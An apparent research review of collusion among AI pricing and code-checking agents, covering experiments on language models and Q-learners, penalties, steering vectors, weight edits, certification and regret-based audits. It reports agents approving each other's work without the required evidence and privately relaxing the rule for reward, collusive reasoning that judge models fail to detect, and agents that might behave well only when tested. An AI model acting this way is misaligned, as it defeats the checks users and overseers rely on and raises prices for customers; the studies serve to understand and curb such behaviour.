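Real sellers differ from one another more than two copies of GPT-4 do. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested which differences matter, mainly with the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made agents patient or short-sighted by changing the period over which the prompt told them to maximise profit. The table shows how far prices ended above the competitive level:

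| Sellers | Price rise |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| Two short-sighted language models | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| A language model and a Q-learner with a fixed policy | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
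| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

Most of these results agree with the theory of retaliation. A short-sighted seller cares too little about future punishment, and one that can't see its rival's past prices doesn't know when to punish. The rise with three sellers, which took longer to develop, is harder to explain. It may be partly because a third seller lowers the Nash price and leaves more room above it. With the demand formula that Fish and colleagues used, the monopoly price is 31% above the Nash price for two sellers and about 46% above it for three.

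On this evidence, shops A and B are unlikely to collude, since one uses reinforcement learning and the other a language model. But Keppo and colleagues watched such pairs for only 1,000 periods, and Q-learners need about a million periods to learn to collude with each other.

Collusion between Q-learners can also break down when one of them meets a new rival. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) attributes this to each policy fitting the partner it was trained with. Results for language models vary between models. When Garra used DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat the experiment by Fish and colleagues, 76% of runs with the prompt about profitability ended above the Nash price, compared with 29% of runs with the prompt about undercutting.

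The sellers in such experiments may have learnt badly rather than learnt to collude. Abada and Lambin, cited in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), argue that some apparent collusion comes from too little exploration. A seller that tries a price cut just when its rival happens to cut too will get a poor result and may never try again. Both sellers then keep their prices high, although neither would punish the other for cutting them.

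Frick tested one-period price cuts and found that in 36% of cases the rival's response made the cut unprofitable, so the sellers had learnt an effective threat. Where high prices had no such protection, a cut would have been profitable, but typically by only hundredths of a percent, so the sellers had little incentive to correct their mistake.

The remedy depends on why prices are high. If neither seller has explored enough, more experiments with lower prices could bring them down. But if the sellers retaliate against price cuts, they learn from each experiment that cutting prices is unprofitable.

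### Approving work without the evidence

Agents can also collude where there are no prices. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) introduces a game in which two language-model agents check each other's work, much like the two coding agents that approve each other's code unread. In the version Cahyono used, each agent tests a short program against its specification and records whether it has a bug. The agents then exchange two rounds of messages, limited to 200 characters, and each accepts or rejects the other's work.

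Under the rules, an agent may accept its partner's work only if it has received the partner's complete test log. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and never fit into the messages, so an agent can obey the rule only by rejecting. But an agent earns 10 points whenever its verdict matches whether the partner did the task correctly, and accepting usually earns those points. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept.

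Cahyono reports that Shi and colleagues found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models. Some pairs openly agreed to waive the rule, while in others one agent privately relaxed it. It's debatable how bad this is, because the rule was impossible to satisfy and the accepted work was often sound. But the agents still broke the rule and gained by it, and a user who relied on the check would not have got it.

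Cahyono wanted to know what keeps such collusion going once it has started. For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs at the point where both agents had accepted for the second time, which gave 45 histories. Cahyono then resumed each history several times, changing one thing at a time. The table gives the percentage of the following episodes in which both agents accepted:

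| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33 | 79 | 49 |
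| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward continues, both memories wiped | 12 | 79 | 16 |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward was necessary to start collusion. It was much less important for sustaining collusion, since even pairs that had begun with an explicit agreement kept to it after they learnt that the reward had stopped.

The penalty may have been too weak to show much. If the points add up, an agent that is certain its partner's work is correct gains 10 points for accepting it and loses 10 for breaking the rule, so it ends with zero, the same as for wrongly rejecting the work. If it is only 90% certain, it averages $-1$ for accepting and $+1$ for rejecting. With GPT-6-Luna, the audit message, which named the violation, worked much better than the unexplained loss of points.

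Cahyono replaced one agent in a pair with a fresh copy by wiping its memory. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, which ended the pair's collusion. But the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. When the reward continued, the newcomer gradually learnt to accept unverified work too. Within five episodes, collusion had formed again in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 with Gemini, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 when both agents were new. DeepSeek pairs always colluded, with or without an experienced partner.

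Bringing in a different model did little to stop collusion, which returned in 69 of 90 such runs. The Q-learners' collusion, by contrast, depends on a particular partner. The language models had apparently learnt that a summary is good enough evidence, and they could apply that lesson with any partner.

The agents kept what they had learned in their memory, along with the whole history of the game. Deleting only part of that memory often did not stop the collusion. Deleting the old messages between the agents cut collusion to 0% with GPT-6-Luna and 45% with Gemini, but it stayed at 100% with DeepSeek. Deleting the agents' private reflections had little effect with any of the three models. In a small pilot where GPT-6-Luna agents remembered only their latest episodes, collusion lasted as long as some of those episodes had been rewarded.

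Finally, Cahyono removed the cause by letting the agents send complete logs, then planted faults in one agent's work to see whether the other would still accept it. GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek rejected the faulty work all 45 times, and Gemini rejected it 43 times, so the agents had not become careless in general. But the test can't show that they would respect another impossible rule, because sending complete logs made this one possible to follow.

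These results all come from one game, and Cahyono selected pairs that had started to collude within ten episodes, which may be the most persistent pairs. A pilot in the pricing game failed because even fresh agents did not price competitively, so it could not distinguish persistent collusion from habit. It is still unknown how long shop B's agent would keep charging 30 euros after the reason for it had gone.

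### Changing the market

The marketplace can also change the conditions agents trade under without changing the agents. Garra compared three ways to do this in the market used by Fish and colleagues, with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the prompt that leads to high prices. The outcome measure was the average price, scaled so that 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price.

Without intervention, the result was 0.57. A warning in the prompt that an authority was monitoring the market lowered it to 0.24, but six of the seven runs still ended above the Nash price. A financial penalty lowered it to 0.08. In each period, Garra subtracted from a seller's profit the accumulated damage from that seller's overcharging, multiplied by the probability of detection. That probability depends on how far the market price is above the Nash price. The agents did not know the formula and saw only that high prices earned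 less than before. This works much like the penalty in constrained learning, but the regulator applies it to the payoffs, so the regulator needs no access to the agents.

A third seller that set random prices around the old Nash price had the largest effect, at $-0.37$. Threats can't deter a random seller, and it takes customers from the other two, so the effect reflects both less collusion and ordinary competition. Prices fell below the new Nash price, which a regulator may not want. Garra calls the results exploratory because they come from seven runs per condition and a single model.

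Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written rule with an enforced one on a larger scale, with 90 runs for each. Two firms sell two products and decide how much of each to make, and the price of a product falls as the total quantity rises. Firms can collude here by dividing the market, for example if one makes nearly all the kettles and the other nearly all the toasters. The researchers measured how concentrated each market is by adding up the squares of the firms' shares. With sales of 80 and 5, this comes to

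$$\left(\tfrac{80}{85}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{5}{85}\right)^2 \approx 0.89,$$

compared with 0.5 for an equal split. They combined this figure with a measure of how much each firm specialises, compared both with their values in the Nash equilibrium, and rated each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe).

Without any rule, half the runs showed severe collusion. With a written ban on collusion in the prompt, 44% did, and GPT-5 Mini's average rating got worse. However, Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion in their pricing game, so the effect seems to depend on the setting.

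Under the enforced rule, a program monitored quantities and market shares, issued warnings, then imposed fines of 35 to 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and could suspend a firm. Only 5.6% of runs were severe. The principle is that punishment deters collusion if

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi,$$

where $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from colluding for one round, $p$ the probability that the evidence leads to a punishment, and $S$ the expected loss if it does. If a 30-euro kettle brings shop A an extra 40 euros a day and the marketplace catches it a quarter of the time, the punishment has to cost the shop at least 160 euros.

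The enforcement program had to stay active, taking action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposing 427 fines. It monitored concentration and specialisation, which the researchers also used to measure success, so both the program and the researchers' measurements could have missed firms that kept profits up in another way. Total profits did fall by 16%, but the fines may account for some of that.

### Weights, memory and incentives

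A change to one agent can remove only what that agent contributes to the collusion. Shop A's agent, like a Q-learner, stores everything it learns from the market in its policy. If that policy includes retaliation, an edit could in principle remove the retaliation. But shop B's agent may hold its price at 30 euros because its model predicts that a price cut would lead to a price war, whether or not shop A would start one. The edit to shop A's agent would then change nothing unless shop B's agent tried a price cut and discovered that cuts had become safe.

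The language models in these experiments had fixed weights, so only their memories changed as collusion developed. The weights still influenced how easily it developed. After Cahyono wiped both agents' memories but kept the reward, collusion returned within five episodes in all 15 DeepSeek runs but in only 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs. Editing a model or training it further might make it less inclined to start colluding, but none of these studies tested how an altered model behaves when it reads a colluder's notes.

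Cahyono's replacement experiment suggests what to expect from changing a single agent. The new agent had no trace of the old collusion, which is the most an edit could achieve by removing what an agent has learnt. It followed the rule as long as there was no reward for breaking it. Once there was a reward, it accepted unverified work in 40% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 49% with Gemini and 79% with DeepSeek. To do better, an edit would have to make the agent resist a reward it can still see and earn. Otherwise, the marketplace also has to clear shop B's notes and make sure that 30 euros no longer pays better than 22.

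## Can editing remove collusion?

In a simulated market, an edit lowered the prices set by two colluding language models almost to the competitive level, but only while it was applied. The edit was a steering vector, which changed the models' activations but not their weights. *Position* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, reports this result and argues that firms should have to get AI agents certified before letting them make market decisions. No published study appears to have tested ROME, MEMIT or an unlearning method on collusion.

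The sellers were two copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with seven billion weights that reasons in writing before it answers. They competed in the market Fish and colleagues used, where the Nash price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925, and their prompt told them to maximise long-run profit. They kept no notes between periods. Each run started with a round of prices within 0.05 of the Nash price, so any collusion had to develop over the next 300 periods. Over 20 runs, the price averaged 1.669 and the profit gain averaged 0.442.

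### A vector built from consequences

Building a steering vector requires examples of two opposite behaviours. The researchers chose theirs by looking at what happened next in the market, so nobody had to judge which reasoning sounded collusive. They returned to every period of ten finished runs and played the game forward from there ten times, for ten periods each time. The average profit gain in these continuations estimates how collusive the market is about to become. If it is 0.30 from one period and 0.45 from the next, whatever the agents wrote and did in between counts as a shift of 0.15 towards collusion.

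They chose the 50 largest shifts towards collusion and the 50 largest towards competition, leaving out the first two rounds, which always had an outsized effect. An appendix instead describes the selection as the 50 periods with the highest expected gain and the 50 with the lowest. Expected gain can be high simply because prices were already high, so a vector built from such periods would partly represent the state of the market rather than the agent's contribution to it.

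For each example, the researchers averaged the activations over the agent's written reasoning. They took the difference between the collusive and competitive averages, scaled it to length one, and added it at a chosen strength to layer 18 of 28 for every token the model generated. The table's last column shows the probability that a copy of the same model would answer "Yes" when asked whether an agent was colluding, after reading that agent's reasoning.

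| Strength | Average price | Profit gain | Judged collusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 1.494 | 0.013 | 32.4% |
| −35 | 1.506 | 0.045 | 33.6% |
| −15 | 1.529 | 0.162 | 32.8% |
| 0 | 1.669 | 0.442 | 34.3% |
| +15 | 1.675 | 0.400 | 33.5% |
| +35 | 1.738 | 0.625 | 32.4% |
| +50 | 1.766 | 0.781 | 33.7% |

At a vector strength of −50, the profit gain was too small to distinguish from zero, and the price was about two cents above the Nash price. At +50, the sellers colluded more successfully than when their prompt told them to collude, which gave a gain of 0.611. The effect depended on the layer, and at layer 26, near the end of the network, the vector's strength was almost unrelated to profits.

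### Instructions and fines

The researchers compared steering with simpler remedies:

| Remedy | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.669 | 0.442 |
| Notice that the government monitors behaviour | 1.619 | 0.278 |
| Instruction to avoid collusion | 1.900 | 0.188 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | 2.068 | 0.013 |
| Fines set by another copy of the model | 1.641 | 0.393 |
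| Steering at −50 | 1.494 | 0.013 |

Putting the definition of a cartel in the prompt produced the same profit gain as the steering vector, but customers paid an average of 2.068 with the definition and 1.494 with the vector. The higher average was above even the monopoly price, so the sellers lost customers and profit. Profit gain falls when sellers compete, but also when they price badly. Under the plain instruction to avoid collusion, the average price was 1.90 but the profit gain was only 0.188, so a regulator who looked only at profits would have concluded that the instruction worked. The sellers' prices must have swung widely or been far apart, because their gain would have been almost 1 if both had charged a steady 1.90.

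Larger models follow such instructions better. With GPT-5.4, the plain instruction lowered the average price from 1.554 to 1.474 and the gain from 0.202 to zero. In Keppo and colleagues' market, an instruction to avoid collusion sent the prices of two patient sellers 29% below the competitive level, further than a regulator would want. Steering clearly beat prompting on a small model that followed the instruction badly, but it has yet to show an advantage on a model that follows it well.

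### Other sellers, prices and models

When the researchers steered all three sellers, profits still followed the strength of the vector closely, with a correlation of 0.91 across the seven strengths, compared with 0.97 when they steered both of two sellers. The correlation was 0.93 when they steered one of two sellers and 0.82 when they steered two of three. When they steered only one of three, it dropped to 0.49, which could easily be chance with seven data points.

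These correlations measure how consistently profits rise and fall with the vector, but not how far they fall. A gain that dropped from 0.44 to 0.40 could produce the same correlation as one that dropped to 0.01. *Position* reports only correlations for partly steered groups, so we can't tell whether steering shop A alone would bring the kettle's price anywhere near 22 euros.

The vector also worked when the researchers multiplied the price scale by 3.2 and by 10, with correlations between the vector's strength and profit of 0.97 and 0.86. At the larger scale, however, the correlation with price was 0.46 and not statistically significant. The paper's benchmark prices for these markets don't match its demand formula, which gives a Nash price of 4.71 instead of the 3.69 listed. A wrong benchmark wouldn't affect the correlations, since it would shift and rescale all the profit gains in the same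 way.

The researchers also used the same examples of reasoning to build vectors for five models from another family, Qwen3, with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. At −50, all five had profit gains between −0.007 and 0.062. In the smallest model, profits did not follow the vector reliably, which the researchers attribute to its poor play even without steering. The 14-billion-weight model had a profit gain of almost exactly zero, but its customers still overpaid, because its average price was 1.569, about a fifth of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

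### Reasoning that doesn't reveal the prices

As the steering strength rose from −50 to +50, the sellers went from competing to taking most of the monopoly profit, but one judge's estimate of the probability of collusion stayed between 32% and 34%. To check whether this was specific to that judge, the researchers used seven models as judges and also asked for a score from 1 to 10. Averaged over the judges, neither measure had a statistically significant relationship with steering strength. Judges can recognise collusion when the text contains it, though. An explicit instruction to collude raised one judge's average score from 3.42 to 6.35.

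The researchers conclude that steering changed the agents' behaviour without changing the meaning of their reasoning, but the individual scores support a narrower conclusion. Llama-3.3-70B gave the most competitive agents 7.60 and the most collusive ones 3.22, and its scores fell steadily in between. The reasoning must therefore have changed in some way that affected this judge's scores, but in the wrong direction. Someone who knew the scores were reversed could have used them to detect steering, but an inspector who simply asked the model about collusion would have accused the wrong sellers.

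### The case for certification

Competition law in the largest economies punishes firms that agree to fix prices but mostly tolerates tacit collusion, largely because people find it hard to sustain without communicating. *Position* argues that reasoning agents weaken this justification. The agents reach high prices without exchanging messages, so investigators have no agreement to find. Their owner's prompt may forbid collusion, and their reasoning may look innocent. *Position* therefore calls for firms to demonstrate before deployment that their agents behave competitively.

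Under their proposal, the tests would stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers couldn't train agents to pass them. An agent would have to avoid excess profits and also set sensible prices near the Nash price, which would rule out the erratic sellers in the table above. It would face copies of itself, competitive sellers and known colluders. The certificate would cover one prompt template and would become void after further training, extra instructions or changes to the activations. The researchers recognise that an agent might detect the test and behave well only during it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. They suggest looking for signs of this in the agent's activations, and steering the agent away from treating the situation as a test.

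The researchers also respond to several objections, including that a small simulated market is a poor guide to real ones, where demand is uncertain and costs vary. When they varied demand randomly by up to 50%, the profit gain stayed between 0.45 and 0.48. They add that real markets may make collusion easier, because they have predictable seasons and stable sets of competitors. But real sellers also differ in patience and information, and Keppo and colleagues found that such differences weaken collusion.

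Another objection is that a petrol station may lawfully copy the price across the road, so a machine should be free to do the same. The researchers reply that the law allows such copying because it is hard to prevent or prove among people, and that agents may be much better at it. Some critics would rather adapt existing law to judge firms by the effects of their prices. California has already made it easier to sue over collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. The researchers answer that prices can be high for innocent reasons, so a court would still need a way to tell whether collusion caused them.

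The researchers doubt that technical safeguards or competition between AI vendors would solve the problem, because firms want agents that raise their profits and vendors would compete to supply them. They seem right about the incentives. But the paper also claims that a firm's instructions hardly matter because reasoning models are inherently inclined to collude, and its own results for GPT-5.4 contradict this. Those results support testing each model more than presuming that every reasoning model will collude.

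### Cooperation that depends on two words

If a model had one internal direction for cooperation in general, an editor could weaken it and expect collusion to decline in every market. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports a finding that resembles such a direction, using the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Pricing has a similar structure, with a high price corresponding to cooperation.

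When asked for a move without any reasoning, three models with 32 to 72 billion weights cooperated in every round against copies of themselves, while Llama-3-8B almost always defected. To see how it reached that decision, the researchers checked which move each layer would produce if it were the last layer. Llama-3-8B favoured defection through the first three quarters of its layers. Its probability of cooperating then rose to 95% at layer 30, before the final layer cut it to 39%. A 70-billion-weight model showed a similar late rise, but its final layer cut the probability only to 82%.

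In Llama-3-8B, the researchers could control the choice through a single direction. If $v$ is a vector of length one and $h$ the activation, they replaced the part of $h$ along $v$ with a fixed amount $c$:

$$h \leftarrow h + (c - v\cdot h)\,v.$$

They did this at one layer and only at the last token before the decision. As $c$ went from −30 to +30, the probability of cooperating rose from 0 to 92.5% without ever falling, and the model's text stayed fluent. Adding a multiple of $v$ at three layers also changed the decision, but large multiples made the text degenerate into repetition.

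The effect depended on wording. When the researchers renamed the two moves "Circle" and "Square", the larger models' cooperation rates dropped from 100% to between 36% and 52%, and the late rise disappeared from Llama-3-8B's layers. In six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral names, the larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. The direction did have some effect in the stag hunt, another game in which two hunters do best by going after a stag together but each can safely catch a hare alone. Pushing the model towards "cooperation" made it choose the hare more often. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos count this as partial transfer between games, although a general direction for cooperation should have favoured the stag.

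Repeating the procedure with fresh examples gave vectors that were similar to one another but almost perpendicular to the original. Fixing the activation along one of the new vectors hardly changed the model's choice. An authority that ordered this edit would have to specify the exact vector, because repeating the procedure might produce one that has little effect.

A pricing agent never sees the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", so this vector would probably have little effect on one that prices kettles. The vector in *Position* came from reasoning about prices and still worked when the numbers changed, but the paper kept the description of the product and the market the same. A useful further test would describe the same market in different words and check whether the steered agents still compete.

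### When stated motives and actions diverge

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built vectors for altruism and forgiveness in Qwen 2.5-7B and tested them in simple economic games. In the dictator game, one player receives 100 dollars and decides how much to give another, who has no say. The model gave 15 dollars on average without steering and up to 55 with it.

Steering away from altruism had weaker and less consistent effects. Beyond a moderate strength, it even made the model give more. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to suppress a behaviour, though the model may have had little altruism to suppress. Without any special prompt, it answered about as self-interestedly as when prompted to be self-interested. The colluding sellers started well above the Nash price, so a vector had much more room to lower their prices.

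The forgiveness vector changed what the model wrote more than what it did. In a trust game, the player sends money to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return. When the partner had previously kept everything, a steered model wrote at length about rebuilding confidence, and a judge rated its answers as more forgiving. But it sent less money, often about 30 dollars, as a cautious first step. Similarly, steering shop A's agent toward forgiveness to prevent retaliation could make it write more forgivingly without stopping it from starting a price war.

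Sun and Zhang also made separate vectors for what the model expects of other players. These changed its predictions about others more than the original vectors did. Shop B's agent may keep its price at 30 euros because it expects shop A to retaliate, so editing that expectation might make it willing to try a lower price. But Sun and Zhang used one small model in games that it played only once, so their results don't show what would happen after shop A responded.

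### The closest test of a weight edit

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Must Change*, edited agents' weights to remove a particular way of working together. The agents had learnt in teams by reinforcement learning and shared a single reward, so they weren't colluding against anyone, but the problem is similar to removing collusion. For example, a team might have learnt that one robot blocks a doorway so that another can pass. Its owner now wants the robots to stop doing this, no matter which one blocks and which one passes, and still get through.

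Their method, CARVE, starts with a formal description of the forbidden pattern, which software can check against a record of the team's actions. It then estimates how much each agent's action at each moment contributed to the pattern, by replacing that action with other plausible ones. This shows which decisions to change. To change them with little effect on the rest, CARVE looks for directions $u$ in the space of weights that make the ratio

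$$\frac{u^{\top}G\,u}{u^{\top}(F+\lambda_0 I)\,u}$$

large. Here $G$ measures how strongly a change in the weights affects the forbidden pattern, $F$ measures how strongly it affects behaviour worth keeping, and $\lambda_0$ is a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. CARVE then trains the agents, along these directions only, to imitate alternative joint actions that earn a high reward without completing the pattern. Finally, it searches for situations that bring the pattern back and trains on those too.

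Editing made the pattern 91.4% less frequent on average across five environments, and 83.3% less frequent in the worst situations the researchers could find. The median loss of performance was 5.9%. But in a combat game, the pattern still occurred half the time in the worst situations. In a cooking game it disappeared, but the team lost 45.8% of its performance, apparently because its work had depended on the pattern. Blocking the forbidden action from outside did worse. In the cooking game and two others, it stopped the pattern but left the team with no reward, because the agents kept trying to do what they had learnt.

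CARVE might replace one form of price collusion with another, because it looks for alternatives that keep the reward high, and in the kettle market the high reward is the problem. If the forbidden pattern were "both shops charge 30 euros", two shops charging 29 would avoid it and keep nearly all their profit. The editor would have to describe every collusive pattern or stop protecting the shops' profits. Wu and colleagues judge the edited agents only by their behavior and don't claim that editing removes every trace of the old strategy from the weights.

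### Suppression while the vector runs

A steering vector doesn't remove anything from the model, since the original behaviour returns when the software stops adding the vector. A developer could build the change into the weights, but later training might restore the old behaviour, as it can with other edits. In an appendix, *Position* names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, neither of which it tests, as possibly more durable options that would need more data and might disturb unrelated abilities.

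The pricing experiment is also better evidence that steering can prevent collusion than that it can remove it, because the steered sellers started near the Nash price and stayed there. Shop B's agent, by contrast, would begin with months of 30-euro prices in its records, and Cahyono found in the checking game that agents' memory can sustain collusion even when part of that memory is missing. Steering two sellers halfway through a run, after they had settled on a high price, would test whether a vector can overcome such a history.

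None of these studies measured whether a vector that stops price collusion also stops cooperation that people want. The prisoner's dilemma results suggest that it might. When Llama-3-8B, which defects, played against any of the larger models, both ended up defecting in nearly every round, although the larger models always cooperated with one another. One such agent could be enough to end collusion in a market, but it could also end useful cooperation in a team of coding agents just as quickly. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos warn that pushing an agent towards the Nash equilibrium also makes it more likely to exploit cooperative partners, for example when negotiating or sharing resources.

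The steering experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, but similar interventions can work in much larger models. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) changed how a 284-billion-weight model decoded an accomplice's secret signals. They did not test whether this reduced collusion.

### Who would apply the edit?

Even if a vector reliably made shop A's agent compete, the shop might not want to pay for an edit that mostly helped its customers. In the simulated market, a seller that switched alone from the monopoly price to the Nash price would earn slightly more until its rival followed, and then both would earn a third less than before.

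A firm could also use the same technique in the other direction, to raise prices. At +50, the vector raised profits by more than an instruction to collude did, with nothing incriminating in the prompt and no change in the judged probability of collusion. Prices may also rise without the firm intending it. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes what happens when a developer repeatedly rewrites prompts to improve an agent's results. After three rounds, the prompts included rules for keeping a steady discount relative to the market leader and for avoiding tied prices, which help sellers move their prices in parallel. Such routine tuning could gradually bring an edited agent back towards high prices.

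The marketplace is better placed to require an edit, but it may have little incentive to. Each simulated seller takes in about 69.4 per period at the Nash price and about 70.2 at the monopoly price, so a marketplace that charged a percentage of sales would earn almost the same at either price. It might care more about losing customers to other sites. A developer that supplied both shops could build the vector into its service, but the shops could then switch to a developer that didn't.

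The remaining option is for authorities to make collusion more expensive than competition. Idowu and colleagues list sanctions, audits, and leniency for firms that report a cartel among the mechanisms that could carry over from human markets. Leniency might give a shop that had steered its agent towards high prices a reason to admit it before its rival did. Certification would require the edit before the agent started trading, but *Position* lists preventing firms from quietly reversing it afterwards among the problems still to solve. An inspector would have to test the agent that sets the prices, with the software and prompt the shop uses every day, and repeat the test after each update.

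## What constraint would rule out collusion?

Constrained policy optimisation can limit any quantity that a developer can write as a cost $C(s,a)$. Collusion is hard to write this way because it is a relation between policies. Suppose both shops charged 30 euros on Monday and shop A charges 30 again on Tuesday. If shop B would stay at 30 whatever A did, and 30 is A's most profitable price, A is competing. If A would earn more today by charging 28 but stays at 30 because B would respond with ruinously low prices for a week, A is colluding. The cases differ in how B would respond to a price cut, but the state and action are the same, so a cost that depends only on state and action has the same value in both.

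A developer therefore has to limit something measurable that usually goes with collusion.

### Prices, messages and reactions

The obvious constraint is a cap on price, but the right cap differs from market to market. In the standard pricing game the Nash price is 1.473, and a cap at that level would end collusion there. If every price and cost in the game is 3.2 times as large, the Nash price is about 4.71, and a cap of 1.473 would force sellers to charge less than half of what a unit costs them. A cap of 4.71 in the original game would allow even the monopoly price of 1.925. Adding a third seller to the original game lowers the Nash price to about 1.37, so a cap of 1.473 would let sellers charge more than the Nash price. A regulator who knew the right price for every market could impose it directly, without constraining how anyone learns.

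A cap can also be relative. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning agents set prices for competing platforms. The learning rule penalised a platform whenever its price exceeded the market average, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. This rule doesn't require knowing the competitive price, but its effect depends on whose prices go into the average. If the average covers only shops A and B, and they raise their prices together, neither exceeds it.

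Counting messages is easier than calculating competitive prices, but limiting messages would not rule out collusion, because Q-learners collude without sending any. In *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024), each agent tries prices and sees what it earns, without knowing that it has a competitor. If two identical agents both learn by a deterministic rule, they always end up at collusive prices, presumably because they try the same prices at the same time and never see what undercutting would earn. With a broad class of rules that keep some randomness, agents never end up at collusive prices in the long run. Requiring agents to experiment at random would therefore help in the deterministic case.

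Another option is to limit how strongly an agent reacts to its rival, since retaliation often keeps prices high. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* does something close to this with a method called CURB. It compares the probabilities that an agent gives to its prices after the rival has undercut, $\pi(\cdot \mid D)$, with those after the rival has not, $\pi(\cdot \mid C)$. The agent then learns from the reward

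$$r - \lambda\,\big\lVert \pi(\cdot \mid D) - \pi(\cdot \mid C)\big\rVert_{TV},$$

where the double bars stand for the total variation distance between the two. For two sellers, the paper proves that any collusion that rests on punishment requires a distance of at least

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\Delta}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}},$$

where $\Delta$ is what the punishment costs the seller that cut its price. With a large enough $\lambda$, learning can't settle on a pair of policies that uses such threats. In experiments, CURB substantially reduced collusion among Q-learners, both when they set prices and when they set quantities. It also worked with deep Q-networks, which replace the Q-learner's table with a neural network.

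CURB uses a fixed penalty. A limit would instead have to be below $\varepsilon^*$, which can be tiny. In the standard game, a punishment must cost a seller at least the 7.42 it gains by undercutting the monopoly price. If profits range over about 35 and the discount factor is 0.95, $\varepsilon^*$ is about 0.01. The proof's guarantee then holds only if the agent's price probabilities shift by less than about one percentage point in response to its rival.

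Such a limit would also forbid ordinary competition. A seller might expect its rival to repeat yesterday's price and choose the price that earns the most today. It would charge 1.66 after the rival charged 1.925, and 1.473 after the rival charged 1.473. The distance between those two responses is 1, the largest possible, even though the seller is not threatening its rival. A seller that always charges the Nash price incurs no penalty under CURB, but real sellers have to find a new price whenever costs change, and a rival's price is often good evidence of what that new price should be.

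### Regret

Regret allows a seller to react to its rival and doesn't require anyone to know the competitive price. It measures how much more the seller would have earned with the best fixed alternative, given what the others did. Let $u(p, \tilde p_t)$ be the seller's profit if it charges $p$ while its rival charges $\tilde p_t$, and let $p_t$ be the price it really charged. Its average regret over $T$ periods is

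$$\max_{p}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(p, \tilde p_t) - u(p_t, \tilde p_t)\big].$$

Suppose both sellers in the standard game charge 1.925 in every period. Each earns 33.75 per period. If the rival's price stayed the same, a seller could have earned 41.17 by charging 1.66, so its regret is 7.42 per period. At the Nash price, regret is zero because neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone. The calculation uses only prices and profits, so regret is the same whether the sellers keep the price high because they fear retaliation, never tried a lower price, or follow old notes.

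The demand formula gives these values for other prices:

| Price both charge | Profit of each | Most a seller could have earned | Regret | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 22.30 | 22.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.530 | 24.62 | 24.73 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.603 | 27.36 | 27.90 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 1.750 | 31.67 | 34.28 | 2.60 | 0.82 |
| 1.925 | 33.75 | 41.17 | 7.42 | 1 |

Regret rises slowly at first. At a price of 1.603, it is only 2% of a seller's profit, yet the sellers already take 44% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. A limit on regret that sounds strict can therefore still allow much of the collusion.

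A constrained learner could in principle work with a limit on regret. Regret is below $d$ exactly when no single alternative price would have earned more than $d$ extra, so a seller with 15 possible prices needs 15 constraints, one for each price. To check them, the seller has to estimate how much it would have sold at prices it didn't charge.

### An audit based on regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose that regulators check regret from the records that pricing algorithms keep. They use a stricter measure called calibrated regret or swap regret. Instead of one alternative for the whole period, it allows a rule $\sigma$ that assigns a replacement to each price the seller used:

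$$\max_{\sigma}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(\sigma(p_t), \tilde p_t) - u(p_t, \tilde p_t)\big].$$

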